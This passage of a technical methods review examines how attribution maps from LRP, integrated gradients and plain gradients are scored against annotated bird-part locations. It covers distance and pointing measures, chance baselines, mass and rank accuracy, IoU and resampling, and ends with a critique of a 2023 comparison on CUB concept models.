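Saralajew and colleagues filter the pairs further, keeping only those where the concept is labelled present, the worker's certainty was at least 3 out of 4, the network predicts the concept and the point is visible. About 68,000 pairs pass for a network trained on class-level labels and 77,000 for one trained on instance-level labels. Requiring a positive prediction removes the cases where the network missed the concept, and requiring a positive label removes false positives, such as a "brown wing" prediction for a grey-winged bird, where a misplaced peak might explain the error. Because these filters depend on the network and its labels, the two networks are scored on different sets of pairs. A fair comparison would use only the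 pairs that pass for both.

### From a map to a single position

A colour image has three values per pixel, and the attribution methods score each one separately, so the three scores must be combined before the peak can be found. Suppose the channel scores are (5, −4, −1) at one pixel and (1, 1, 1) at its neighbour. Adding them gives 0 and 3, so the neighbour is the peak. Taking the largest absolute value gives 5 and 1, so the first pixel is the peak. Adding suits IG and LRP because it preserves the map's total. It suits the plain gradient less well because a colour neuron may respond mainly to differences between channels, which cancel in the sum.

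The peak's location also depends on whether signed or absolute scores are used. For IG and LRP, the highest signed score marks the pixel that contributed most in favour of the concept, which is the pixel the test needs. In the 2023 maps, the bird's eye was often the most positive or most negative area, so absolute values would move more peaks to the eye and increase the distances for wings and tails. For the plain gradient, the sign shows whether brightening a pixel would raise or lower the neuron's score. A neuron for "black wing" may have a negative gradient all over the wing, because brightening those pixels would lower its score. The signed peak could then fall anywhere except the wing, so absolute values are the more sensible choice. Neither option suits every method, so it is worth reporting both.

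Blurring the map before taking the peak favours areas over single pixels. In a 5×5 average, an isolated spike of height 10 shrinks to 0.4, while a broad patch of height 2 keeps its value. This helps noisy maps most. Furby and colleagues averaged IG over noisy copies of the image with SmoothGrad, and their LRP rules already spread relevance over neighbouring pixels, but they did not smooth the plain gradient. Applying the same blur to every map, at several widths, shows how much of a difference between methods is due to noise.

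Too much blur pulls the peak towards the middle of all the relevance. In the limit, the peak reaches the centroid, the average position weighted by the map, and Ramachandram measures distance from there. If a map has equal weight on the beak and the tail, its centroid lies between them, where there may be no relevance.

When several pixels share the highest value, most software returns the first one it reaches, reading from the top left. If a program has enlarged a coarse map into blocks of 8×8 equal pixels, every reported peak is about 5 pixels diagonally up and to the left of its block's centre. In a map that is zero everywhere, the reported peak is the top-left corner of the image, 211 pixels from the middle of a 299-pixel square. Averaging the distance over all tied pixels removes the bias. Blank maps should be counted separately, because the method has failed to give any location.

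### From the position to a distance

The peak is in the coordinates of the network's input, so the click has to be converted from those of the original photograph. In a photograph of 500×375 pixels, a click at (300, 150) moves to about (179, 120) if the program resizes the whole photograph to a 299-pixel square, and to about (200, 112) if it cuts a 299-pixel square out of the middle. Using the wrong conversion misplaces the click by about 21 pixels. A crop can also remove the annotated part, in which case the pair has to be excluded.

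On a coarse map, the peak's row and column must also be converted to pixel coordinates. Saralajew and colleagues used BagNet-33, a network in which each map position depends only on a 33×33-pixel patch of the image. Neighbouring patches are 8 pixels apart, so the patch for column $v$ is centred at pixel $16 + 8v$, and rows work the same way. Multiplying the row and column by 8 without adding 16 would place every peak 16 pixels too far left and 16 pixels too high, an error of about 23 pixels.

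When a part comes in pairs, the test needs a rule for which point to measure to. If a bird's wings are marked at (100, 150) and (200, 150) and the peak is at (110, 150), the distance is 10 pixels to the nearest wing and 90 to the other. Ramachandram merges the wings into one point at their average, which is 40 pixels from the peak. Saralajew and colleagues use the nearest visible point, which is the fairest reading of "wing" but makes the test easier. For a random peak in a 299-pixel square and two points 100 pixels apart around the centre, the expected distance is 122 pixels to one fixed point but 92 to the nearest of the two. Wings, legs and eyes therefore need their own chance distance.

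Dividing the distance by the image width makes results comparable across resolutions but doesn't correct for the size of the bird. Dividing by the diagonal of the bird's bounding box corrects for size, since 40 pixels is a third of a 120-pixel diagonal but a seventh of a 280-pixel one. Saralajew and colleagues describe their distance as normalised by the box diagonal, but their formula divides by 224, the width of the input in pixels. Their cut-off of 0.15 is therefore about 34 pixels. They had already cropped each photograph around the bird, so the width probably serves as a rough measure of the bird's size.

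### Averages and radii

Very different sets of maps can have the same mean distance. If seven peaks out of ten are 20 pixels from the click and three are 200 pixels away, the mean is 74 pixels, although no peak is close to that distance. The median is 20 pixels, which doesn't reflect the three failures. The share of peaks within a chosen radius separates the two groups and limits the influence of stray peaks at the image border.

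The radius should match the size of the part. If a bird's wing covers 8% of a 299×299-pixel image, its head 4% and its foot 0.8%, discs of the same areas have radii of about 48, 34 and 15 pixels. The 0.15 cut-off corresponds to 45 pixels, which would suit the wing but be three times too large for the foot.

Too large a radius hides differences between networks. With a radius of 0.15, Saralajew and colleagues found 42% of peaks within the radius for the network trained with class-level labels and 48% for the one trained with instance-level labels. With a radius of 0.50, both reached 95%. A random point would fall within 0.50 of the image's centre 79% of the time, so the larger radius is a weak test. Plotting the share of peaks against the radius avoids having to pick one.

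Hit rates within a radius and average distances can also rank models differently. Ramachandram reports both for networks with one attention map per bird part. One version, given no information about part locations, put 2.9% of its peaks within one patch of the annotated point. Another, trained on automatically generated part positions, put 10.8% there, but its average distance was larger, at 6.70 patches against 5.95. Distances were measured from the centroid and hits from the peak, which may explain some of the reversal. The second version's predictions may also have been less conservative, so that they were right more often but further off when wrong.

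The order of averaging also affects the score. Averaging over all pairs gives the most weight to common concepts and visible parts. For a related score, Huang and colleagues average over the images of each concept and then over concepts, so rare concepts count equally. Either way, results for separate parts should be reported with the total, because they can differ widely. The 42% above combines 80% for head concepts with 18% for the body and 1% for the tail.

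### What a map without information would score

Simple geometry gives a first idea of the chance distance. The last column of the table will matter for the shortest 10% of distances.

| Peak and annotated point | Average distance | In pixels | Average of shortest 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two random points in a square of side $L = 299$ | $0.521L$ | 156 | 38 |
| Random point in the square, and its centre | $0.383L$ | 114 | 36 |
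| Two random points on a disc of radius $R = 100$ | $0.905R$ | 91 | 22 |
| Random point on the disc, and its centre | $0.667R$ | 67 | 21 |

The exact factors for the first three averages are $(2+\sqrt2+5\ln(1+\sqrt2))/15$, $(\sqrt2+\ln(1+\sqrt2))/6$ and $128/(45\pi)$. All four rows assume that random points are equally likely to fall anywhere in their shape and that the two points are independent.

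The disc, which stands for the bird, covers 35% of the image. Its distances grow in proportion to its radius, so a bird with a radius of 70 pixels would give an average of 63 pixels instead of 91. Real birds are longer than they are wide, and their beaks and tails lie at the ends, further from a random point on the body. But the disc does show that the average distance drops from 156 pixels to 91 if the map's peak merely falls somewhere on the bird, and to 67 if it always falls in the middle. The 2023 average of around 100 pixels for LRP is better than that of a random point in the image, but not that of a random point on this disc.

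The chance distance for the real photographs is the average of $D$ over a thousand random shuffles of the annotated points. Each shuffle leaves every peak where it is and randomly reassigns the annotated points for one part, such as the tail, among the images. This preserves the tendency of birds to sit near the middle of photographs, and any tendency of the method to peak there, and breaks only the link between a map and the part's position in that image. If $k$ of $B$ shuffles give a distance no larger than the real one, the estimated probability of getting a distance that small by chance is $(k+1)/(B+1)$.

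The shuffled distance needs to be measured separately for each method. Suppose one method's distance is 95 pixels before shuffling and 97 after, while another's is 110 before and 150 after. The first method has the shorter distance, but its maps contain almost no information about where the part is. The second method's peaks are less accurate, but they do follow the part.

Fixed guesses are a harder test, and they need no shuffling. One can guess the centre of the image, the centre of the bird's box, or the average position of the part in the training photographs. Ramachandram computes such averages to give the attention maps a starting point:

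$$\mu_P = \frac{\sum_i v_{i,P}\, q_{i,P}}{\sum_i v_{i,P}},$$

where $q_{i,P}$ is the annotated point of part $P$ in training image $i$, and $v_{i,P}$ is 1 if the part is visible and 0 if not. The distance from $\mu_P$ to the points in the test photographs is what someone could achieve without looking at the image. Ramachandram's network without part locations gives a sense of how low such figures can go. According to the paper, attention in such a network tends to collapse towards the middle of the bird. Its 5.95 patches come to about 56 pixels on a 299-pixel image, even though it hardly ever found the right part.

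Another useful control is a map that does not depend on the network under test. *The effectiveness of feature attribution methods* (Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen, 2021), a study of whether attribution maps help people judge a classifier's answers, included maps from a separate program that highlights the most conspicuous object in a picture. The distance from such a map's peak to the annotated point would show how close one can get by finding the bird without knowing anything about the concept.

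Of these controls, only the part's average position separates finding the wing from finding the bird. Saralajew and colleagues test this difference within one photograph. They take pairs of concepts with the same description, such as "brown wing" and "brown breast", and check whether the peak for "brown wing" is closer to the wing than to the breast. If the test runs in both directions, a map that gives both concepts the same peak scores 0.5. The network with class-level labels scored 0.519, and the one with instance-level labels scored 0.569. The first network therefore barely distinguished one part from another, even though 42% of its peaks fell within the radius.

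### Averaging the shortest 10%

Furby and colleagues also report the average of the shortest 10% of distances, to remove noisy maps. The ranking of the methods stayed much the same. But averaging only the shortest distances selects maps by the outcome being measured, so it keeps noisy maps whose peaks happen to land near the click and discards clean maps whose peaks are far from it.

Even random peaks look good after such a selection. Two random points in the 299-pixel square are 156 pixels apart on average, but the closest tenth of such pairs average 38 pixels. On the disc, the closest tenth average 22 pixels. Comparing those distances with the size of a wing would wrongly suggest that random maps can find it. The methods may also be scored on different photographs, since IG and LRP may do best on different tenths.

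The average of the shortest 10% of distances is informative when compared with the same average from shuffled annotations. If the first is 20 pixels and the second 35, some maps do find the part. Noisy maps have to be identified without using the annotated point. For instance, one could add slight noise to each photograph several times and keep only the photographs in which the peak stays in place for every method. The threshold for peak movement has to be fixed before looking at the distances, and all the methods have to be scored on the same photographs. A map with a stable peak may still be poor, but selecting for stability doesn't guarantee short distances.

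### How certain is the average?

Distances from the same photograph are not independent. The test set has 5,794 photographs, so if the 68,000 pairs all come from it, there are about 12 per photograph. Furby and colleagues saw that different concepts often had similar maps in the same image, so one misleading branch can spoil a dozen distances at once. With $m$ pairs per image and a correlation of $\rho$ between their distances, the usual standard error is too small by a factor of

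$$\sqrt{1+(m-1)\rho}.$$

For $m = 12$ and $\rho = 0.5$ the factor is about 2.5.

Resampling whole photographs solves this problem. Each resample contains as many photographs as the test, drawn with replacement, so some can appear more than once and others not at all. All the concepts in a photograph stay with it. The average distance is recomputed for each of a few thousand resamples, and the reported range contains the middle 95% of these averages. The same procedure works for the median distance or the share of distances within a given radius.

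We can compare two methods by computing the result for both on each resampled set of photographs and recording the difference. Some photographs are hard for every method, perhaps because the bird is large or oddly posed, and pairing the results by photograph cancels much of this variation. Suppose both methods have distances with a standard deviation of 60 pixels across 1,000 photographs and a correlation of 0.7. The standard error of the difference is 2.7 pixels if we treat the two sets of results as independent, and 1.5 if we pair them. A difference of 4 pixels would be inconclusive in the first analysis and fairly clear in the second.

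This range accounts only for variation from the choice of photographs. Photographs of the same species share plumage and, in most studies, labels, so a claim about new species requires resampling whole species. Retraining the network can also move the peaks. Furby and colleagues trained each model three times and kept the best one, so their distances don't measure this variation. Running the test on all three networks would have given some information about it.

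### The concept location metric

Aysel and colleagues replaced the distance with a yes-or-no question in their concept location metric: does the annotated point lie in the most active part of the map? They tested post-hoc concept bottleneck models, which add concepts to a network that someone has already trained. For each concept, a linear classifier learns to separate about 100 images that have it from 100 that don't, using the network's last features averaged over the image. The classifier's weights $c_{jk}$ then combine the $d$ feature maps $E_{ik}$ from before the averaging into a concept map,

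$$F_{ij} = \frac{1}{d}\sum_{k=1}^{d} c_{jk}\,E_{ik},$$

which they enlarge to the size of the photograph. The region $\Omega_{ij}$ consists of the highest-scoring pixels, up to a share $\alpha/12$ of the image. With $\alpha = 1$ this is roughly the area they allow for one of 12 body parts. The score for image $i$ is

$$\text{CLM}_l = \frac{1}{l}\sum_{j\in \text{top } l} \mathbf{1}\big[\,q_{ij}\in\Omega_{ij}\,\big],$$

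where $q_{ij}$ is the annotated point and the sum covers the $l$ concepts that contributed most to the predicted species.

Huang and colleagues also check whether the annotated part lies inside a concept's region, but a region covering the whole photograph would always pass a test like that. Fixing the region's area prevents this and makes the chance level easy to calculate, since a random point falls in $\Omega_{ij}$ with probability $\alpha/12$. The last column below uses the disc from the table of chance distances and a fixed round region in its centre.

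| Share of image in the region | Score, top concept | Score, top five | Random point | Fixed central region, disc model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/12 | 13.3% | 12.9% | 8.3% | 24% |
| 1/4 | 33.4% | 31.8% | 25% | 71% |
| 1/2 | 59.0% | 53.9% | 50% | 100% |

Aysel and colleagues emphasise that 41% of the points lie outside the region even when it covers half of the image. The comparison with chance is more damaging, because a random half would miss 50%. The scores are also far below those of the fixed central region. Real birds are not centred discs, so the last column overstates the central region's scores, but the gap is large enough to suggest that the maps often miss the bird's body or include much of the background with it.

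The region $\Omega_{ij}$ follows the shape of the map and can consist of several pieces. A map with its peak on the head and a slightly lower maximum on the wing can therefore pass the test for "brown wing", even though its peak is far from the annotated point. This makes the metric less sensitive to a single stray pixel. If the region were a disc around the peak, the metric with $\alpha = 1$ would equal the share of peaks within 49 pixels of the annotated point on a 299-pixel image. The metric does not distinguish a near miss from a distant one.

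The choice of concepts also differs. Aysel and colleagues score whichever concepts mattered most for the species, and according to the labels, the top one was present in only 49% of the test photographs. In one example, the most important concept for an American redstart with a black throat was "white throat". The map can correctly locate the throat even though the predicted colour is wrong. Saralajew and colleagues' filters would exclude that case. Aysel and colleagues also acknowledge that their way of making maps may not capture a concept's location correctly, so a low score could result from a problem with the map or the model. However, the metric doesn't depend on those maps, and one could compute it for LRP, IG and plain gradients from the same annotated points.

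## Scoring maps against a marked region

If people draw a box around a wing instead of clicking on it, or mark all of its pixels to make a mask, a program can check whether the map's peak is on the wing and also score the rest of the map. In the formulas below, $S$ is the set of pixels in the annotated region, $|S|$ is the number of pixels in $S$, $N$ is the number of pixels in the image, and $R(u)$ is the map's value at pixel $u$.

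### The peak

The pointing game comes from *Top-down Neural Attention by Excitation Backprop* (2016), which compared maps for objects in crowded photographs. For each category of object, such as "dog", the score is

$$\text{PG} = \frac{\text{hits}}{\text{hits} + \text{misses}}.$$

For the category "dog", a photograph counts as a hit if the map's peak lies on any dog in it. The final score is the average over categories, so rare categories count as much as common ones.

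The pointing game scores a map only by the position of its highest pixel. This is an advantage if the network recognises dogs by their faces, because the map doesn't have to cover the whole dog. But a peak one pixel outside the region counts the same as a peak on the other side of the image. The distance pointing game would distinguish between these two misses.

The 2016 experiments also widened every region by 15 pixels on each side. This made the comparison fairer to class activation mapping (CAM), whose maps were only 7 cells across on the shorter side. On an image 224 pixels across, each cell is 32 pixels wide, so the margin is about half a cell. The margin helps small regions most, because it expands a 20×20 pixel box to 50×50, more than six times its area, but enlarges a 200×200 box by only about a third. Pointing scores for a bird's eye or foot are therefore hard to interpret without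 knowing the margin.

### Mass and rank

Arras, Osman and Samek (2020), in *Ground Truth Evaluation of Neural Network Explanations with CLEVR-XAI*, proposed two measures that use more of the map. Their network answers questions about computer-generated scenes, such as "What material is the tiny cyan sphere?", and the program that draws each scene also supplies an exact mask of the sphere. Mass accuracy is the share of the relevance that lies inside the mask:

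$$\text{Mass} = \frac{\sum_{u \in S} R(u)}{\sum_{u} R(u)}.$$

The formula gives a share only if no value is negative. With relevance of 5 inside the region and 3 and −4 outside it, the result is 5/4. Setting the negative value to zero gives 0.63, and taking absolute values gives 0.42. Arras and colleagues tried ten ways of turning three colour channels into one non-negative value, and reported whichever worked best for each method and measure. This shows what each method can achieve, but it inflates the scores because the researchers used the same masks to choose the processing and to score the result. Choosing the processing on separate images avoids this.

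Mass accuracy ignores where the relevance falls within the region and how far away the rest is. Rank accuracy, also called top-k intersection, ignores the size of the values as well. It takes the $K = |S|$ highest pixels, $T_K$, and counts how many are in the region:

$$\text{Rank} = \frac{|T_K \cap S|}{|S|}.$$

Mass accuracy can reach 1 even if all the relevance is on a single pixel in the region. Rank accuracy reaches 1 only if every pixel in the region outranks every pixel outside it, so Arras and colleagues' statement that neither measure requires the relevance to fill the object is true only of mass accuracy. If a network uses a small part of the region, pixels with little relevance fill the rest of the top $K$, whether they are inside the region or outside it.

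### Overlap and average distance

Overlap measures first turn the map into a region. Let $B$ be the set of pixels whose value exceeds a threshold $\theta$. The intersection over union (IoU) is

$$\text{IoU} = \frac{|B \cap S|}{|B \cup S|}.$$

*Saliency-Bench* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2023) averages this score over the images in each of eight annotated datasets. The score equals 1 only if $B$ and $S$ match exactly, so it penalises a map that marks only the part of an object the network used. It also depends on the threshold $\theta$ and ignores differences in relevance above it.

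Chen, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Framework for Uncertainty-Aware Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, avoid choosing $\theta$ by letting $B$ contain the $|S|$ highest values. They study electrical signals, where the annotated region is the stretch of time that contains a disturbance. With $r$ for the rank accuracy, the intersection then has $r|S|$ elements and the union has $(2-r)|S|$, so

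$$\text{IoU} = \frac{r}{2-r}.$$

On any single image, this version therefore ranks maps exactly as rank accuracy does.

None of these measures records how far the misplaced relevance is from the region. Nyiri and Gibaru (2025), in *Relative Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*, measure this for a variant of LRP designed to avoid dividing by small numbers. They compute each pixel's distance $d(u,S)$ from the mask, which is zero inside it, and average over the most relevant $p$% of pixels, $T_p$:

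$$\bar d = \frac{1}{|T_p|} \sum_{u \in T_p} \frac{d(u,S)}{c}.$$

Nyiri and Gibaru normalise by the constant $c$ to make images comparable, because masks differ in size. Dividing by the square root of the mask's area would correct for mask size, while dividing by the image diagonal would correct only for resolution.

They say the average shows whether the relevant pixels are grouped or scattered, but a tight cluster far from the object also gets a large distance. The chosen percentage also affects the score. If a wing covers 8% of the image and $p = 20$, the top pixels must include at least 12% of the image outside the wing. Even a perfect map then has a distance above zero, and at most 40% of its top pixels can be inside the wing. Setting $|T_p| = |S|$ removes this limit.

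### Two maps, opposite verdicts

Take two maps of 5×5 cells, with an annotated region of 2×2 cells in rows 2–3 and columns 2–3:

$$A = \begin{pmatrix} 1&1&1&1&1\\ 1&10&0&1&1\\ 1&0&0&1&1\\ 1&1&1&1&1\\ 1&1&1&1&1 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad B = \begin{pmatrix} 0&0&0&0&0\\ 0&5&5&6&0\\ 0&5&5&0&0\\ 0&0&0&0&0\\ 0&0&0&0&0 \end{pmatrix}.$$

| Measure | Map A | Map B | Better map |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peak | hit | misses by 1 cell | A |
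| Mass accuracy | 10/31 = 0.32 | 20/26 = 0.77 | B |
| Mass accuracy after squaring every value | 0.83 | 0.74 | A |
| Rank accuracy | 0.25 | 0.75 | B |
| IoU, cells above 50% of the maximum | 0.25 | 0.80 | B |
| IoU, cells above 90% of the maximum | 0.25 | 0 | A |
| IoU, four highest cells | 0.14 | 0.60 | B |
| Average distance of the four highest cells | 1.19 | 0.25 | B |

Map A has one strong value in the right place and a little relevance everywhere else. The peak depends only on the strong value, but mass accuracy depends on the total, and the 21 weak cells add up to more than the 10. Real images have far more background. If a wing covers 8% of a 299×299-pixel image and pixels outside it have on average a tenth of the relevance of pixels on it, mass accuracy is only 0.47.

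Map B covers the whole region, but its highest value lies just outside it. Integrated gradients can produce such a map when it peaks at the edge of a feature. This barely lowers mass and rank accuracy, but it counts as a miss in the pointing game unless a margin around the region is allowed.

Squaring the values leaves the peak and the rank accuracy unchanged but reverses the maps' order on mass accuracy, because it gives high values more weight. This matters for plain gradients, which Arras and colleagues tested with and without squaring. A gain in mass accuracy from squaring doesn't mean the map's high values have moved towards the object.

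Such a reversal occurred in one of Zhang and colleagues' tests, in which a ResNet-18 network classified photographs as showing a man or a woman. IG had the highest average IoU of six methods, 0.344, and the lowest pointing score, 0.214. An image's IoU cannot exceed the share of highlighted pixels that lie in the region, so on average at least 34% of IG's highlighted pixels lay there, but its highest pixel did in only 21% of images. Isolated spikes could explain this gap, as could a difference in how the two measures processed the maps.

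Mass accuracy and overlap can also disagree. Chen and colleagues made occlusion maps, which show how much the network's confidence changes when a window of the signal is covered. Averaging the maps from five networks instead of using one network's map raised IoU from 0.651 to 0.671 but lowered mass accuracy from 0.613 to 0.601. Averaging probably put more of the right moments among the highest values but left more weak relevance spread over the rest of the signal. The method that scores best in a study can therefore depend on which of these measures it reports.

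### Large and central regions

A peak at a random pixel falls inside the region with probability $|S|/N$. A uniform map has a mass accuracy of $|S|/N$, and a map with its pixels in random order has the same rank accuracy on average. In the 5×5 example $|S|/N$ is 0.16, so map A's mass accuracy of 0.32 is twice that of a uniform map. If the region covered half the image, a uniform map would score 0.5, and 0.32 would be worse than that.

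Large marked regions can make a measure useless for comparing methods. In eight of Chen and colleagues' 15 classes of disturbance, the disturbance fills most of the signal, and almost every method reaches an IoU of about 0.997. They therefore report the other seven classes separately. In those classes, averaging the five networks' maps has a larger effect, raising IoU from 0.257 to 0.299 and lowering mass accuracy from 0.173 to 0.147.

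Enlarging the region can never lower mass accuracy. Arras and colleagues score their maps against the object in question and against all the objects in the scene. The second score is at least as high as the first, but it only measures how much of the relevance falls on objects rather than on the empty background.

$|S|/N$ is too low a reference for photographs, because people tend to put the subject in the middle. In *Top-down Neural Attention by Excitation Backprop*, always pointing at the centre scored 69.5% on PASCAL VOC 2007 and 27.7% on COCO, two collections of everyday photographs. The scores fell to 42.6% and 19.4% on a harder subset, limited to images where the target covers less than a quarter of the picture and another category of object is present. Part of the gap between the collections may arise because the test used boxes for VOC and tighter masks for COCO.

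*Real Time Image Saliency for Black Box Classifiers* (Dabkowski and Gal, 2017) gives similar reference scores for overlap on ImageNet. In this test, a program thresholds the map and draws the tightest box around what remains. The box counts as an error unless its IoU with an annotated box exceeds 0.5.

| Box | Localisation error |
|---|---|
| From plain gradient maps | 41.7% |
| Fixed central box covering half the image | 46.3% |
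| From CAM maps | 48.1% |
| From LRP maps | 57.8% |
| Whole image | 59.7% |

The gradient maps beat a box chosen without looking at the photograph by less than five points, and the CAM and LRP maps did worse than that box. The task is so easy because the annotated boxes are often large. The IoU between a box around the whole image and an annotated box equals the share of the image that the annotated box covers, and it is above 0.5 in 40.3% of the images, so an annotated box must cover more than half the picture in those images.

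A single stray pixel can stretch the tightest box, so LRP's result doesn't show that most of its relevance was in the wrong place. In map B, the box around the cells above half the maximum measures 2×3 cells and has an IoU of 0.67, which counts as a success. One more high value in the bottom right corner would stretch the box to 4×4 cells and cut the IoU to 0.25. Stray pixels could also stretch the boxes for the gradient maps, but the error rates come from an earlier study that tried several thresholding techniques, which may have suited some methods better than others.

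For bird parts, the part's average position can again be the reference, this time as a fixed point or region scored with the same measure as the maps.

### When many pixels share the highest value

The pointing game assumes that a map has one highest pixel. Some methods divide the image into patches and give every pixel in a patch the same score, so the highest value belongs to a whole patch. If only one of these pixels has to be in the region, a patch that just overlaps its edge counts as a hit. A blank map would score 100%, because all its pixels tie and some of them are always inside the region.

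The advantage is large even for small patches. Suppose an image of 224×224 pixels contains a square region 50 pixels wide. A random pixel falls inside the region about 5% of the time. A square patch 25 pixels wide, placed at random with no information about the object, overlaps the region about 11% of the time, if we ignore the edges of the image.

With $M$ for the set of tied pixels, a fairer score for each image is

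$$h = \frac{|M \cap S|}{|M|},$$

which is the probability that a random pixel from $M$ is inside the region. *Playing the Network Backward* made a similar correction by drawing one of the tied pixels at random, and KernelSHAP, a method that scores patches, lost its lead in the pointing game.

Ties also affect measures that use several pixels. In map A, 21 cells tie for second place, and the program has to take three of them to fill the top four. All 21 are outside the region, so rank accuracy is 0.25 whichever three it takes. The average distance is 1.19 cells if it chooses at random but 0.85 if it takes the first three in reading order, because the region is near the top of the map.

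### Matching the measure to the annotation

If the annotation is only a click, the natural measure is the distance from the click to the map's peak. A box makes the pointing game possible, but mass accuracy is less reliable then because the box also contains background. A circle fills 79% of the smallest square around it, and a thin diagonal tail fills much less of its box. Relevance on the background inside the box counts as correct, so *Playing the Network Backward* used masks instead of ImageNet's boxes.

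If a mask is available, mass accuracy and the pointing game are the best pair when the network may need only part of the region, as it might for "brown wing". Rank accuracy and IoU make sense when the whole region should matter, but they would penalise a network that recognised the wing's colour from a few feathers.

For small parts such as eyes and feet, hits are rare and a wide margin can be larger than the part itself. The average distance from the mask is more useful for these parts because it still separates near misses from distant ones. "White underparts" can cover much of the bird, so that distance may be close to zero for any map concentrated on the bird. Comparing the map's mass accuracy with that of a uniform map over the whole bird is a better test there.

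## The comparison on bird parts

The 2023 comparison of LRP, IG and plain gradients followed up on puzzling results from 2021, when Margeloiu and colleagues found that the map for "wing pattern" covered the whole bird and that no method's map for "leg color" picked out the leg. They saw this in both a jointly trained model and an independently trained one. The class loss therefore can't be the whole explanation, because in independent training it never reaches the concept neurons.

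Some of the spread may have come from how they made the maps. The bird dataset has a separate concept for each wing pattern, and they averaged the maps for solid, spotted and striped wings into one "wing pattern" map. A bird normally has at most one of these patterns, so the average includes maps for patterns the bird lacks. They also judged the maps by eye, on photographs from the training set, and did not measure how far any map was from the wing.

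They suspected the map methods as well as the models. To investigate this, Furby and colleagues added LRP and measured the distance from each map's peak to the annotated point, which let them compare the methods numerically.

### The network and the settings

Furby and colleagues trained VGG-16 with batch normalisation, starting from ImageNet weights, to predict the 112 class-level concepts. The network has 13 convolutional layers and three fully connected ones. For the distance test they chose the independently trained model because it had the highest concept accuracy, 96.85%. A network could get much of that accuracy by always answering "absent", since most labels are "absent". An olive-sided flycatcher has 21 of the 112 concepts, so such a network would score 81% on that species.

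They measured the distances on validation photographs. In a doctoral thesis, *Interpreting Concept Models For Effective Human-Machine Collaboration*, first author Furby (2025) adds that these were 20% of the original training photographs, which comes to about 1,200. The table lists each method's settings and the details missing from both accounts.

| Method | Settings | Not reported |
|---|---|---|
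| LRP | α = 1, β = 0 in the first seven convolutional layers, LRP-ε in the next six, LRP-0 in the three fully connected layers | Size of ε, treatment of batch normalisation |
| IG | SmoothGrad noise with a standard deviation of 0.2 and a "batch size" of 25 | Reference input, number of steps |
| Plain gradient | No smoothing | Signed or absolute values |

The "batch size" is presumably the number of noisy copies of each photograph.

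This version of LRP resembles the plain gradient more than you would expect from its list of rules. In a ReLU network, LRP-0 and LRP-ε are close to gradient times input. If Furby and colleagues merged batch normalisation first, the relevance that reaches the top of the seventh convolutional layer is roughly each neuron's activation times its gradient. Only the seven lowest layers use a different rule. A neuron in the seventh layer responds to a square 40 pixels wide, so that rule can move relevance by about 20 pixels at most. The part of the bird that LRP highlights therefore depends mainly on the upper layers, where LRP uses the same gradients as the plain gradient method.

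### The distances

For most bird parts, IG's average distance was about a third larger than LRP's or the plain gradient's, which were about equal. LRP's average was around 100 pixels in images 299 pixels wide, which would put IG's at around 133. The order stayed the same when Furby and colleagues averaged only the shortest 10% of distances. They show the distances for separate parts only in a chart, and don't give numbers for individual parts or name the exceptions in the text.

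In the abstract, they correctly report that LRP had a lower average distance than IG, but they leave out that the plain gradient did as well as LRP. Someone who read only the abstract would choose LRP for finding bird parts. On these results, the plain gradient would work equally well, and it needs one backward pass and no choice of rules.

The reported averages have no margin of error, but the choice of photographs can't explain why IG did worse. If the distances have a standard deviation of 60 pixels, an average over 1,200 photographs has a standard error of about 1.7 pixels. The difference between two averages has a standard error of about 2.4 pixels, even without pairing the results by photograph, and the gap here is around 33 pixels. The missing margin matters more when comparing LRP with the plain gradient, because results described as "similar" could still have a real difference of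 several pixels.

All the distances come from one trained network, so they don't measure variation between networks. Furby reports that concept accuracy varied by only about 0.1 percentage points across three training runs, but networks with the same accuracy can still have peaks in different places.

### Why IG did worse

Furby and colleagues argue that LRP outperforms IG because their LRP rules assign relevance to whole regions, which filters out noise. IG scores each pixel separately.

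The plain gradient's result doesn't fit this explanation. The plain gradient also scores each pixel separately, and it had no smoothing, so if grouping explained the difference, it should have done about as badly as IG. The simpler possibility is that something specific to IG made its peaks worse, though grouping may still have helped LRP while something else helped the gradient by a similar amount.

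Only IG had added noise, and there may have been a lot of it. A loader for the bird dataset, PyTorch Concepts' *Source code for torch_concepts.data.datasets.cub*, follows Koh and colleagues' processing and rescales pixel values to between −0.25 and 0.25. Furby trained the bird models with a modified version of Koh and colleagues' code, so he probably kept this scale. The noise's standard deviation of 0.2 would then be 40% of the full range. Pixel values in an ordinary photograph have a standard deviation of roughly a quarter of the range, so the noise would vary more than the image itself.

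Averaging 25 copies removes only part of this. IG multiplies each pixel's averaged gradient by the difference between the pixel and the reference. With noise added, and if the gradients are similar in every copy, that factor becomes

$$x_i - x'_i + \bar\eta_i, \qquad \text{where } \bar\eta_i \text{ has standard deviation } \frac{0.2}{\sqrt{25}} = 0.04.$$

A leftover of 0.04 is small for a typical pixel, but the peak depends on the most extreme pixel. Among the image's 89,401 pixels, the largest leftover in one colour channel is typically about 0.17, while the rest of the factor never exceeds 0.25 if the reference is zero. A background pixel that has a large leftover by chance could therefore become the peak.

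Even without noise, multiplying by the pixel difference could make IG less accurate. Zero is mid-grey on this scale, so a zero reference gives grey plumage almost no attribution and gives more to white sky and black branches. The plain gradient isn't multiplied by this difference. LRP does use pixel values in the first layer, but only to divide each neuron's relevance among the pixels in its 3×3 patch, so a bright sky can't reduce the bird's relevance.

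A few more runs on the same network would separate these causes. Running IG without noise would show the effect of the noise. Averaging the plain gradient over the same 25 noisy copies would show whether noise also harms a method that doesn't multiply by pixel values, and running gradient times input would show the effect of the multiplication alone. Furby and colleagues ran each method with one setting, so their result applies to IG with this much noise and doesn't show that IG in general is worse at finding bird parts.

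### What 100 pixels amounts to

A distance of 100 pixels is shorter than the average of 156 pixels between two random points in the image. This comparison favours the attribution maps, because birds tend to be near the middle of a photograph. The table below instead treats the bird as a centred disc, with the annotated point equally likely to be anywhere on it.

| Where the peak falls | Average distance, disc of radius 100 | Average distance, disc of radius 110 |
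|---|---|---|
| Anywhere in the image | 129 | 132 |
| Anywhere on the bird | 91 | 100 |
| Always in the middle of the bird | 67 | 73 |

LRP and the plain gradient, with distances of around 100 pixels, do about as well as a peak placed at random on a bird 220 pixels across. IG, at around 133 pixels, does about as well as a peak placed at random in the whole image. The distances therefore give no evidence that any of the three methods found the right part of the bird, and LRP and the gradient may have found only the bird as a whole. The comparison doesn't prove that IG's maps were uninformative, because real birds are not discs and both published figures are rough.

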